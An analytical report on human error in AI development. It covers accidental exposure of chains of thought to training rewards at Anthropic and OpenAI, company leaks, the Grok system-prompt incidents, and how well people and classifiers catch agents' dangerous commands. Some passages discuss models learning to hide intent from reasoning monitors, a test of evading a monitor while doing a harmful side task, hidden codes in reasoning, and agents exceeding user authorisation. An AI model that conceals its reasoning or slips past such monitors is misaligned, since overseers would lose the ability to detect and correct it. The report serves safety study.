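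Mechanics normally refit every part they remove, so disassembly and reassembly present about the same number of opportunities for error. If omissions occur mostly in reassembly, then reassembly must also have the higher rate of omissions. Few of the hospital figures allow rates to be inferred from counts in this way. But this comparison covers only disassembly and reassembly, so it can't show what share of all maintenance errors are omissions.

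The forgotten network exception described earlier fits the same pattern, because the engineer has to open the exception to start the task but can easily move on without closing it.

### Failures of internet services

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied three large services: a portal offering email and other tools, a content-hosting service, and a service whose users mostly read data. They used the companies' problem databases and post-mortem reports to find the causes of 138 failures that users could have noticed.

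Operator error was the leading cause of these failures at the portal and the hosting service. At all three services, more than half of the operator errors that caused them were configuration errors. Most operator errors occurred during normal maintenance, such as replacing hardware or upgrading software, and only a few occurred while someone was fixing another problem. Such maintenance is probably the closest match in the older data to the routine changes people make in an AI pipeline.

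But when Oppenheimer and colleagues examined failures of individual components, they found that hardware and software problems outnumbered operator errors. At the portal, 296 component failures led to only 40 service failures, largely because spare machines took over from broken ones. Spare machines were much less useful against operator errors, because operators tended to edit files that controlled the whole service or a large part of it. Operator errors therefore made up a larger share of service failures than of component failures. They also often took much longer to repair, which would have increased the loss from each one.

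At the service whose users mostly read data, network problems caused 76% of the failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute the difference to simpler and better-tested software, more spare machines and fewer day-to-day changes. If they are right about the changes, operator error caused fewer failures there partly because operators had fewer chances to make mistakes. They did not report how many changes each company made, so readers cannot calculate an error rate per change from their data.

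Their method may also have misattributed some failures, because they assigned each one to the first component that failed and treated operators as components. If a confusing tool led someone to enter the wrong setting, the failure would presumably count as operator error. The data are more than 20 years old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to services today. But an error in a shared setting can still affect every machine that uses it, including the spares.

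### Knight Capital's $460 million omission

One omitted step in a software release can cost more than thousands of ordinary errors. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty release in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

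In late July 2012, Knight's staff began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician failed to copy the code to one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The eighth server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed customers' orders correctly, but the eighth activated the old function. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled each order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function. The server kept sending orders, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

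Staff had an opportunity to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building, but their monitoring tool did not show the firm's limits and could not stop the orders automatically.

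The omission looks like a lapse, although the SEC does not explain why the technician missed the server. Knight lost as much money as 46,000 ordinary release errors would cost at a hypothetical $10,000 each. This case is famous because it was so expensive, and a single case can't show how often such omissions happen.

Analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether to attribute Knight's $460 million loss to the missed copying step, which was routine, or to several bad engineering decisions. Knight's engineers had left unused code on live servers, reused an old setting and moved a safety-critical counter without retesting the function that relied on it. The firm also had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally. These were latent conditions in Reason's sense, and the missed step would probably have done little harm without them. The SEC's case was about Knight's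 controls, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle it (SEC, 2013).

### Which kind of concentration the data support

The evidence differs for each of the four senses in which errors might concentrate at a step:

| Evidence | Most errors | Highest error rate | Most uncaught errors | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication in Boston | Ordering and administration | Unknown | Administration | Ordering and administration, about equally |
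| Laboratory tests | Preanalytical phase | Preanalytical phase in Dessie, by a small margin | Unknown | In the Dutch reports, 10 severe outcomes from the preanalytical phase and 15 from the other two |
| Malpractice claims over diagnosis | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Choosing and interpreting tests |
| Aircraft maintenance | Unknown | Reassembly, if Reason is right about omissions | Unknown | Unknown |
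| Internet services | Hardware and software faults | Unknown | Operator errors, mostly in configuration, at two of three services | Probably operator errors at the same two services |

The table leaves out Knight Capital because a single event can't show how errors are distributed. It shows only that an omission in a routine release can be extremely costly.

The first premise of the argument is therefore true of the hospital data if "errors cluster" means that a few broad stages have most of the errors. The evidence that errors cluster in narrower steps is weaker, and very little of the evidence overall concerns error rates. These counts do not show that routine steps also cause the most harm, and the data on diagnosis suggest that they do not.

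A more consistent pattern is that errors get through where there is little to stop them before they take effect. Nurses had no colleague to catch their errors at the bedside, an operator's change could reach a whole service at once, and Knight's servers sent orders straight to the market. An AI company looking for weak points could start with the steps that take effect before anyone else sees them, such as publishing a package or changing a live setting, even if its staff make more errors at other steps.

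## Slips in routine set-up and release steps

Knight Capital's technician copied the new code to seven servers and left out the eighth. People omit some steps of a procedure much more often than others, and psychologists can partly predict which ones. Easily omitted steps are common in setting up a training run or publishing a release, and AI companies have disclosed several errors in this work since 2025. The companies have seldom said what the people involved intended, so many of the errors are hard to classify.

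### Features that make a step easy to leave out

James Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, called omitting necessary steps the most common type of human error. One of his examples is copying a document page by page on a simple photocopier, where the step people most often leave out is removing the last page of the original.

When photocopying a document, the user has to take each earlier page off the glass to make room for the next one, but no next page prompts them to remove the last. The lid hides it, the finished copies are already in the tray, and the user may be thinking about their next task. Reason found that the effects of these features add up, so a step with several of them is more likely to be missed than a step with one.

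His analysis suggests five features to look for in an AI pipeline:

- The step comes after the person has reached the main goal. An engineer who has finished a test still has to delete the temporary password it used.
- The step is isolated from those around it. A release can go ahead whether or not anyone has written down which risks the company accepted.
- The step has no visible cue. A folder that the public can read may look just like a private one.
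- The step repeats with small variations. Someone who has set up 30 similar tests may give the 31st the usual settings, although it needs a different one.
- The step follows an interruption. An engineer stops halfway through a release checklist to answer a message, then resumes one item too far down.

Repetition can cause slips as well as lapses, because the habitual action may replace the right one.

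Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, tried to explain why people forget steps that come after the main goal, such as taking their bank card from a cash machine after taking the money. On their account, the main goal keeps its steps active in memory. Once people reach the goal, that support disappears, and a remaining step may fade from memory before they get to it. They predicted that people would forget such steps mainly when they had a lot else to remember.

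In an experiment, volunteers learned to operate imaginary equipment on a computer, in a setting borrowed from *Star Trek*. In one procedure, they fired a weapon at a target and, after hitting it, had to switch off a tracking system. They forgot this final step more often than comparable steps elsewhere. They forgot it even more often when they also had to remember letters while they worked, especially if they had less working-memory capacity. Ignorance does not explain the error, because the volunteers had learned the procedure and usually performed it correctly.

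Byrne and Bovair could compare the risky step with similar steps that people rarely forgot. Nobody outside an AI company can make that comparison, because companies disclose the steps that failed but rarely mention the thousands of times staff got a similar step right. Many settings have no visible cue, including ones that engineers enter correctly every day. Finding one of Reason's features at a failed step is therefore only weak evidence that the feature caused the error.

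An omission in a training pipeline can also affect far more than forgetting a page on the photocopier does. Computers repeat whatever settings a person leaves behind, so one omission can affect many thousands of training attempts.

### Chains of thought exposed to training rewards

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Developers monitor it because a model that is going to cheat on a task sometimes writes down its plan. Suppose a model writes that it will copy the expected answers from a test file, and the scoring code lowers its reward because of that sentence. Training may teach the model to stop cheating, or only to stop mentioning it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who found in 2025 that such training does not remove all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. They recommended against putting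 strong training pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models.

Anthropic was also trying to avoid training on Claude Opus 4.5's chain of thought. In a December 2025 update to the model's system card (a public report on its abilities and safety), Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it was continuing this practice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a technical error let reasoning text affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and all involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

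A few days after releasing that model, Anthropic published a second safety report on it, the *Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, the company wrote that it does not train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. That statement turned out to be too strong, because another error that nobody had yet reported had affected the same model.

Anthropic disclosed this second error in April 2026, in the *Alignment Risk Update* for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases, it also exposed the reasoning to preference models, which are AI systems that judge how good a response is. The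 error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic did not give separate percentages for them. The April report repeats the company's sentence about not shaping how reasoning looks, but adds the word "generally".

The 8% share is at least 800 times the share in the earlier disclosure. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic had therefore found a very small error but missed what was probably a much larger one of the same kind.

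In August, Anthropic explained the cause more fully in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff had traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's production training environments. They also found other problems that had arisen as messy code built up. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month.

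The training of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also exposed chains of thought to oversight, but for a different reason. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, attributes the exposure to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. This is compatible with Anthropic's own reports, in which the company acknowledges that some earlier models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid the exposure, an engineer who caused it did not depart from a plan.

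In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI then found that it had made a similar error. Its staff discovered this by scanning past training runs with a system they had built to detect this kind of training automatically.

According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI accidentally exposed chains of thought to some of its graders while training several recent models. A grader is a language model that reads a transcript and gives it a score, which helps set the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI described the error in a post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, and showed Redwood a draft before publishing it.

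Before the scan, OpenAI looked more careful than Anthropic on this point, even to specialists. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had avoided the error or had not yet looked for it.

### How much the exposure mattered

Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic for letting a similar error happen again, arguing that it should have changed its development process after finding the small one. The timing lends this some support. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning in February 2026, when it disclosed the small error, and a wider search then might have spared at least part of that model's training.

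Redwood Research accepts that the direct harm so far is limited, because the affected models are not very dangerous. It is concerned that companies plan to use safety tests to decide how to proceed with much more capable models, and an unnoticed error of this kind could make those tests misleading. Redwood also expects such errors to become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work. However, it notes that Anthropic's case that the models were safe did not rely heavily on chains of thought. Staff may have been more careful with the measures that case did depend on.

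Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for a model of that ability, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Redwood also guessed at how the exposure happened, in what it called wild speculation. It suggested that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all the environments. It estimated that noticing the problem would have taken someone a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

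Anthropic's later explanation fits parts of this account, in that there were several misconfigurations and the number of environments was growing quickly. But Anthropic has not said how it divided responsibility for checking the environments, so Redwood's most important claim about the cause is still a guess.

The effect on the models may have been small, because the reward code could have had access to the reasoning without using it. For example, when a model fills in a spreadsheet or makes a booking on a website, the code may check only whether the spreadsheet is right or the booking went through. This argument is weaker where preference models saw the reasoning, because a model that judges a whole transcript might well mark down a stated plan to cheat. The share of the 8% that involved preference models therefore matters, but Anthropic did not publish it.

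Test results are inconclusive. In one evaluation, researchers told models to carry out a harmful side task without raising a monitor's suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6, which the larger error had affected, mentioned it 26% of the time. Anthropic suggested other possible causes, including early training on reasoning text from previous models. At the time, it had disclosed only the tiny error, so it did not discuss whether the larger one had contributed.

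Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in its choice of words. Researchers trained one copy of the model on its original reasoning about maths problems and another on paraphrases of that reasoning, and the two performed about equally well. This is good evidence against a hidden code in mathematical reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether a model has learned to leave embarrassing intentions out of its reasoning.

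Even Redwood Research doubts that the accidents were the main problem. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training. He thinks most of that effect comes from ordinary training on the models' answers. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, so pressure to make answers look good may spread to the chain of thought.

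To assess the effects of its error, OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed graders' scores, and found no effect that was easy to measure. It then used an existing test of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, without the error and found no difference in the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

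Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about possible effects too small for OpenAI's checks to detect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. If those two graders disagreed 3% of the time, an additional 1% caused by the reasoning would not have been noticeable.

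A small effect could still matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that training GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens (fragments of text). If the grader's scores depended on the reasoning in 1% of the affected 1.5%, that would be 1.5 billion tokens.

In the scenario that most worries Redwood, a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. If the grader penalised those remarks, the model might learn to stop making them without changing the rest of its reasoning. The penalty would have applied to about 15 trajectories per million. (The review gives 150, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) Redwood puts the probability that the training led the models to suppress such statements at roughly 3%. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

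OpenAI's other experiments make a large effect less likely. In all but one, the researchers put pressure on more samples of reasoning than the error had affected in any released model, and the properties they measured did not change. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but was less sure about rare statements of bad intent, which OpenAI had not tested in this way.

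On the available evidence, the accidental grading probably did little damage. Some of that evidence is private, so confidence in this conclusion depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood, which would like to do more reviews of this kind, says OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing the post.

### Two leaks from Anthropic in March 2026

People can make the same kinds of error at different steps in publishing. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made nearly 3,000 internal files public through a misconfigured content management system, the software used to prepare and store material for a website. Five days later, it published a routine update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included the tool's source code. Developers had copied about 512,000 lines of it within hours.

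These figures come from *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026), an opinion article by an entrepreneur who uses the leaks to promote his own approach to computing infrastructure. Shazhaev argues that the source code spread so widely because Anthropic lacked the necessary boundaries around its release process, but he gives no evidence about what checks the company had. Anthropic described the source-code leak as a packaging problem caused by human error. That description rules out an outside attack, but "human error" could mean a slip, a lapse or a mistake.

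The two leaks may have involved similar omissions. Some content systems make every uploaded file public unless the user changes a setting. If Anthropic's worked this way, anyone who uploaded a draft had to remember to change the setting, and the draft would have looked normal if they forgot. Similarly, whoever prepares a software package has to exclude some files, often by naming them in a list. A package with too many files installs and runs normally, so testing the program would not reveal the error.

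In both cases, someone could have made a mistake rather than a slip. An engineer might have checked the package settings carefully and wrongly believed that they excluded the source code. The distinction affects what the company should change, because a reminder helps someone who forgot a step but does little for someone who was sure they had done it correctly.

Anthropic made another error the same week, when it sent a copyright takedown request that reached more than 8,000 code repositories instead of the intended 96. It later corrected the request. Staff may have selected the wrong targets, which would be a slip, or misunderstood how far the request would extend, which would be a mistake.

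The exposures of the unpublished files and the source code differed in how much Anthropic could undo. It could close access to the files and withdraw the faulty package, but it could not recover copies that other people had already made. As with Knight's trades, the error took effect outside the company almost at once.

### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Companies steer a chatbot partly through its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Changing it can be as easy as editing a paragraph, and the new instructions may immediately affect every conversation. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had trouble with such changes three times in 2025. According to its explanations, the incidents involved different kinds of error, though they look similar from outside.

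In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed it after users objected. The employee seems to have made the change they intended, so the error was one of judgement. The employee also broke a rule if xAI required approval at the time, which Babuschkin's statement suggests but does not establish.

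In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies. On this account, someone deliberately broke the rules. Fatigue does not explain why someone would write a political instruction and avoid review, although Bell and Williams found that people make more errors at that hour. xAI did not publicly identify the person or explain their motive.

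The third problem, in July, may have begun with a slip or a mistake during a routine update. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied its instructions. The change had unexpectedly restored old instructions, including instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. The old instructions remained active for 16 hours.

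As at Knight Capital, a routine update reactivated obsolete material, in this case leftover instructions that were a latent condition. xAI has not said whether the engineer forgot to remove them, selected the wrong code or did not know they were there.

All three explanations come from a company under public pressure, and the first two blame an individual employee. They may be accurate, but they don't explain why one person could change the instructions of a widely used product without anyone else's approval. By the May incident, less than three months after the February one, xAI already knew that an employee could do this.

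### How well the cases fit Reason's features

The table separates the features that the published accounts support from those that seem likely given the nature of the step.

| Case | Features supported by the accounts | Features only inferred | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two accidental exposures of reasoning | No visible cue; repetition with variations | Isolated; after the main goal | Slip, lapse or mistake, possibly a mixture |
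| OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning | No visible cue | Isolated; repetition with variations | Slip, lapse or mistake |
| Claude Opus 4's exposed reasoning | None | None | Unclear priorities, closest to a mistake |
| Anthropic's unpublished files | None | Isolated; no visible cue | Slip, lapse or mistake |
| Claude Code's source | Repetition | After the main goal; isolated; no visible cue | Slip, lapse or mistake |
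| Grok, February | None | None | Mistake, probably also rule-breaking |
| Grok, May | None | None | Rule-breaking |
| Grok, July | None | No visible cue | Slip, lapse or mistake, with a latent condition |

The exposed chains of thought fit Reason's analysis best. Engineers at Anthropic were setting up many similar environments, and training ran normally when the reward code had access to the reasoning. An engineer building an environment would presumably have concentrated on whether the model could attempt the task and receive a sensible score. Keeping the reasoning from the reward code served a separate purpose, and the environment would have worked without it, which makes the step isolated. The step may also have come after the engineer's main goal was met, but neither company has described the order in which its staff did the work.

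A lapse is only one possible explanation. An engineer might have forgotten to remove the reasoning text, or passed the wrong part of the transcript to the scoring code, which would be a slip. They might also have assumed that shared software removed the text. Since Anthropic found several misconfigurations, different people may have made different errors.

Anthropic's 8% is a share of training episodes, so it does not show how often engineers got this step wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 training environments that supply equal numbers of episodes, and 80 of them expose the model's reasoning. The engineers may have made 80 separate errors, or they may have copied all 80 environments from one faulty template. Anthropic's error was concentrated in three kinds of task, which suggests a small number of origins, but a few teams could also have repeated the same error independently. OpenAI's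 1.5% is also a share of what the computers did, so comparing it with Anthropic's 8% does not show whose staff were more careful.

None of the accounts mentions an interruption. This is weak evidence against interruptions as a cause, because companies rarely publish what an engineer was doing in the minutes before an error, and the engineer may not remember.

The best-supported feature of these slips is that they gave no visible sign. Anthropic's larger error affected three models before the company disclosed it, and OpenAI's staff found theirs only after building a tool to look for it. Anthropic also says the outside evaluator's test machines were mistakenly left connected to the internet. This may be another example, since the tests still ran.

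But disclosed incidents would tend to have this feature even if it did not make errors more likely. Engineers, like the pilots in Alexander's study, probably correct most visible errors before they cause anything worth reporting.

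## Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer may be the last person who can stop an error that engineers miss in their own work. The earlier worked example assumed that people checking themselves miss 14% of procedural errors and 30% of errors of judgement. In two recent experiments on overseeing AI agents, people missed well over half of the errors. A second reviewer may not help much, because people often miss the same errors.

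Reviewers also can't find errors in material they never receive, such as the evaluation runs that Anthropic left out of its first search for incidents. But they often miss errors in the work they review, too, and researchers have studied why for decades.

### Misses and false alarms

Besides missing errors, a reviewer can reject sound work. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects.

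Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, explains how the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are linked. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each item looks, picks a threshold, and rejects every item above it. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some sound items.

If the impressions of sound and faulty items follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart, the reviewer has these options:

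| Threshold (standard deviations above the average sound item) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

Reviewers who lower their threshold for flagging an item miss fewer faulty items but flag more sound ones, and raising the threshold does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, reviewers have to get better at telling faulty items from sound ones, which may take more skill, more time or better information.

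The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each outcome costs. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost should reject an item when:

(probability of this impression if the item is faulty ÷ probability if it is sound) > (sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If half the items are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the example is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of errors. If only one item in a hundred is faulty, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer misses 90%. A careful reviewer can therefore miss most errors if they consider a false alarm as bad as a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at this lower fault rate is 1 again.

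Claude Code's auto mode shows this trade-off between false alarms and misses. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each risky action, but in auto mode an AI classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

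The second stage checks only actions the first stage would have blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It adds some misses but reduces wrongly blocked actions from 850 to about 40 per 10,000. The miss rates are rough because the set has only 52 actions, so each one changes the rate by about 2 percentage points.

### Rare errors

People seem to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also stopped searching sooner on images where they had found nothing.

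In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that people searching for rare targets also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that their threshold for reporting a target rises, as the theory predicts, and that they don't simply get worse at seeing. Some of the misses may also be mistakes in entering the answer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that most of the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in harder searches, even when people could correct themselves.

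Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in that set. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe's group also found that newly trained airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

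An earlier study, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003), found that varying the share of abnormal cases between 2% and 28% had no significant effect on how well radiologists could tell normal from abnormal cases. However, it measured this ability across all thresholds for calling a case abnormal. A change in threshold alone would not have altered that measure, so the results may not conflict.

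Reading code or an agent's transcript is different from searching a picture, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over. But reviewers probably still miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, because someone who has approved hundreds of sound changes has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. AI companies use automatic filters because people can read so little of what agents do. By picking out suspicious cases, these filters also make real problems less rare in what reviewers see, which may help reviewers catch them.

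### Automation bias and repeated false alerts

People may stop looking for anything a filter does not flag. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. The gauges showed both groups the correct information, but when the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

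The students also followed the aid about 65% of the time when it wrongly recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. An AI reviewer that approves a change before a person looks at it could have either effect on that person.

Automation bias can vary with how accountable people feel for their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable verified more and showed less of this bias.

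When alerts are often wrong, people can start to ignore them even when they are right. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. The doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, but a doctor who has correctly dismissed 20 alerts may not read the next one carefully.

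Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. Automated monitors flagged possible faults in the company's training environments, and a person then decided whether each flag was valid. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It did not say how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the monitors more precise.

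During its month-long freeze on changes in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and fixed them before reinstating them. If 100 out of 1,000 environments are faulty, a monitor that catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will raise 90 valid flags and 90 false ones. A reviewer who dismisses half of those flags could be right every time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are faulty, the same monitor will raise nine valid flags and 99 false ones. As a company fixes its environments, a larger share of flags will be false unless the monitor improves too, and reviewers will have more reason to distrust it.

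Time pressure may also have contributed, because flagged problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them. Anthropic's account does not separate these causes.

### How much a second check adds

Adding a second reviewer to reduce missed errors helps less if the second reviewer is more likely to miss an error that the first one missed.

THERP, the method for estimating error probabilities described above, has an equation for each of five levels of dependence. Each equation uses N, the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone, to calculate the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses.

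| Dependence | Equation | Result if N = 0.1 | Errors that get past both, if the first also misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

Low dependence works as if the second reviewer had a one in 20 chance of failing simply because the first one did, and otherwise reviewed the work afresh. That chance rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions largely by judgement, so the equations are better for seeing how much dependence could matter than for predicting a particular team's results.

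When two reviewers strongly tend to miss the same errors, hiring a better second reviewer hardly helps. Someone who would miss only 1% of errors working alone still misses 50.5% of the errors the first reviewer missed. Making the reviews more independent would help more.

Two reviews of the same work can fail to be independent for several reasons. The second reviewer may relax after seeing that the first approved the work, or the first may relax because a second check is coming. Both may rely on the same misleading summary. Some errors are also harder to see than others, so the errors a competent first reviewer misses tend to be ones a second would miss too, even if the two never communicate.

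### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. *Administering restricted medications in hospital* (Kruse et al., 1992) compared one nurse with two on Australian geriatric wards. Errors occurred in 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so about 71% of the errors remained with a second nurse checking. If the second nurse working alone would have missed one error in ten, this result puts the second nurse's dependence on the first between high and complete.

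Hospital rules often call for independent checks, but nurses may not do them independently. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is an observational study of 5,140 doses that nurses gave at a children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. The second nurse usually already knew what the first had concluded. These checks made little difference to the number or severity of errors.

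When nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, errors were less common and less serious. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

Radiotherapy clinics usually have several checks that examine different things. For example, a physicist reviews the treatment plan, and the staff giving the treatment pause to confirm the details with the patient in the room. In *Quality Control Quantification*, Ford and colleagues (2012) judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each of 292 potentially severe incidents from two clinics. The physicist's review could have detected 63% of them, and no other check could have detected half. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not raise that percentage.

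This result is more optimistic than those for double-checking medicines. However, Ford and colleagues assessed what each check could detect, not what tired staff detected in practice, so their 97% is closer to an upper limit. The contrast still suggests that a second check is more useful when it draws on different information. An AI company might, for example, test a published package from an outside computer instead of asking a colleague to reread the same configuration file.

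### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier company post. The approval rate alone doesn't show how often users miss dangerous commands, because if 99% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Users are more critical of plans than of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because plans come up less often and contain more to disagree with. Many users have also found ways to avoid permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns them off.

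To measure misses directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

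Anthropic also published how many commands only one of them caught, which makes it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, but they caught six. Using these testers as a second check would therefore have reduced the dangerous commands getting through by only 5%, to 110. This is slightly more than what THERP calls high dependence.

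The classifier's block rate barely depended on whether testers had approved a command. It blocked 88% of the commands they had approved, nearly the same as its overall rate. The order matters because the testers caught so few commands that even a modest overlap with the classifier removed much of what they could add.

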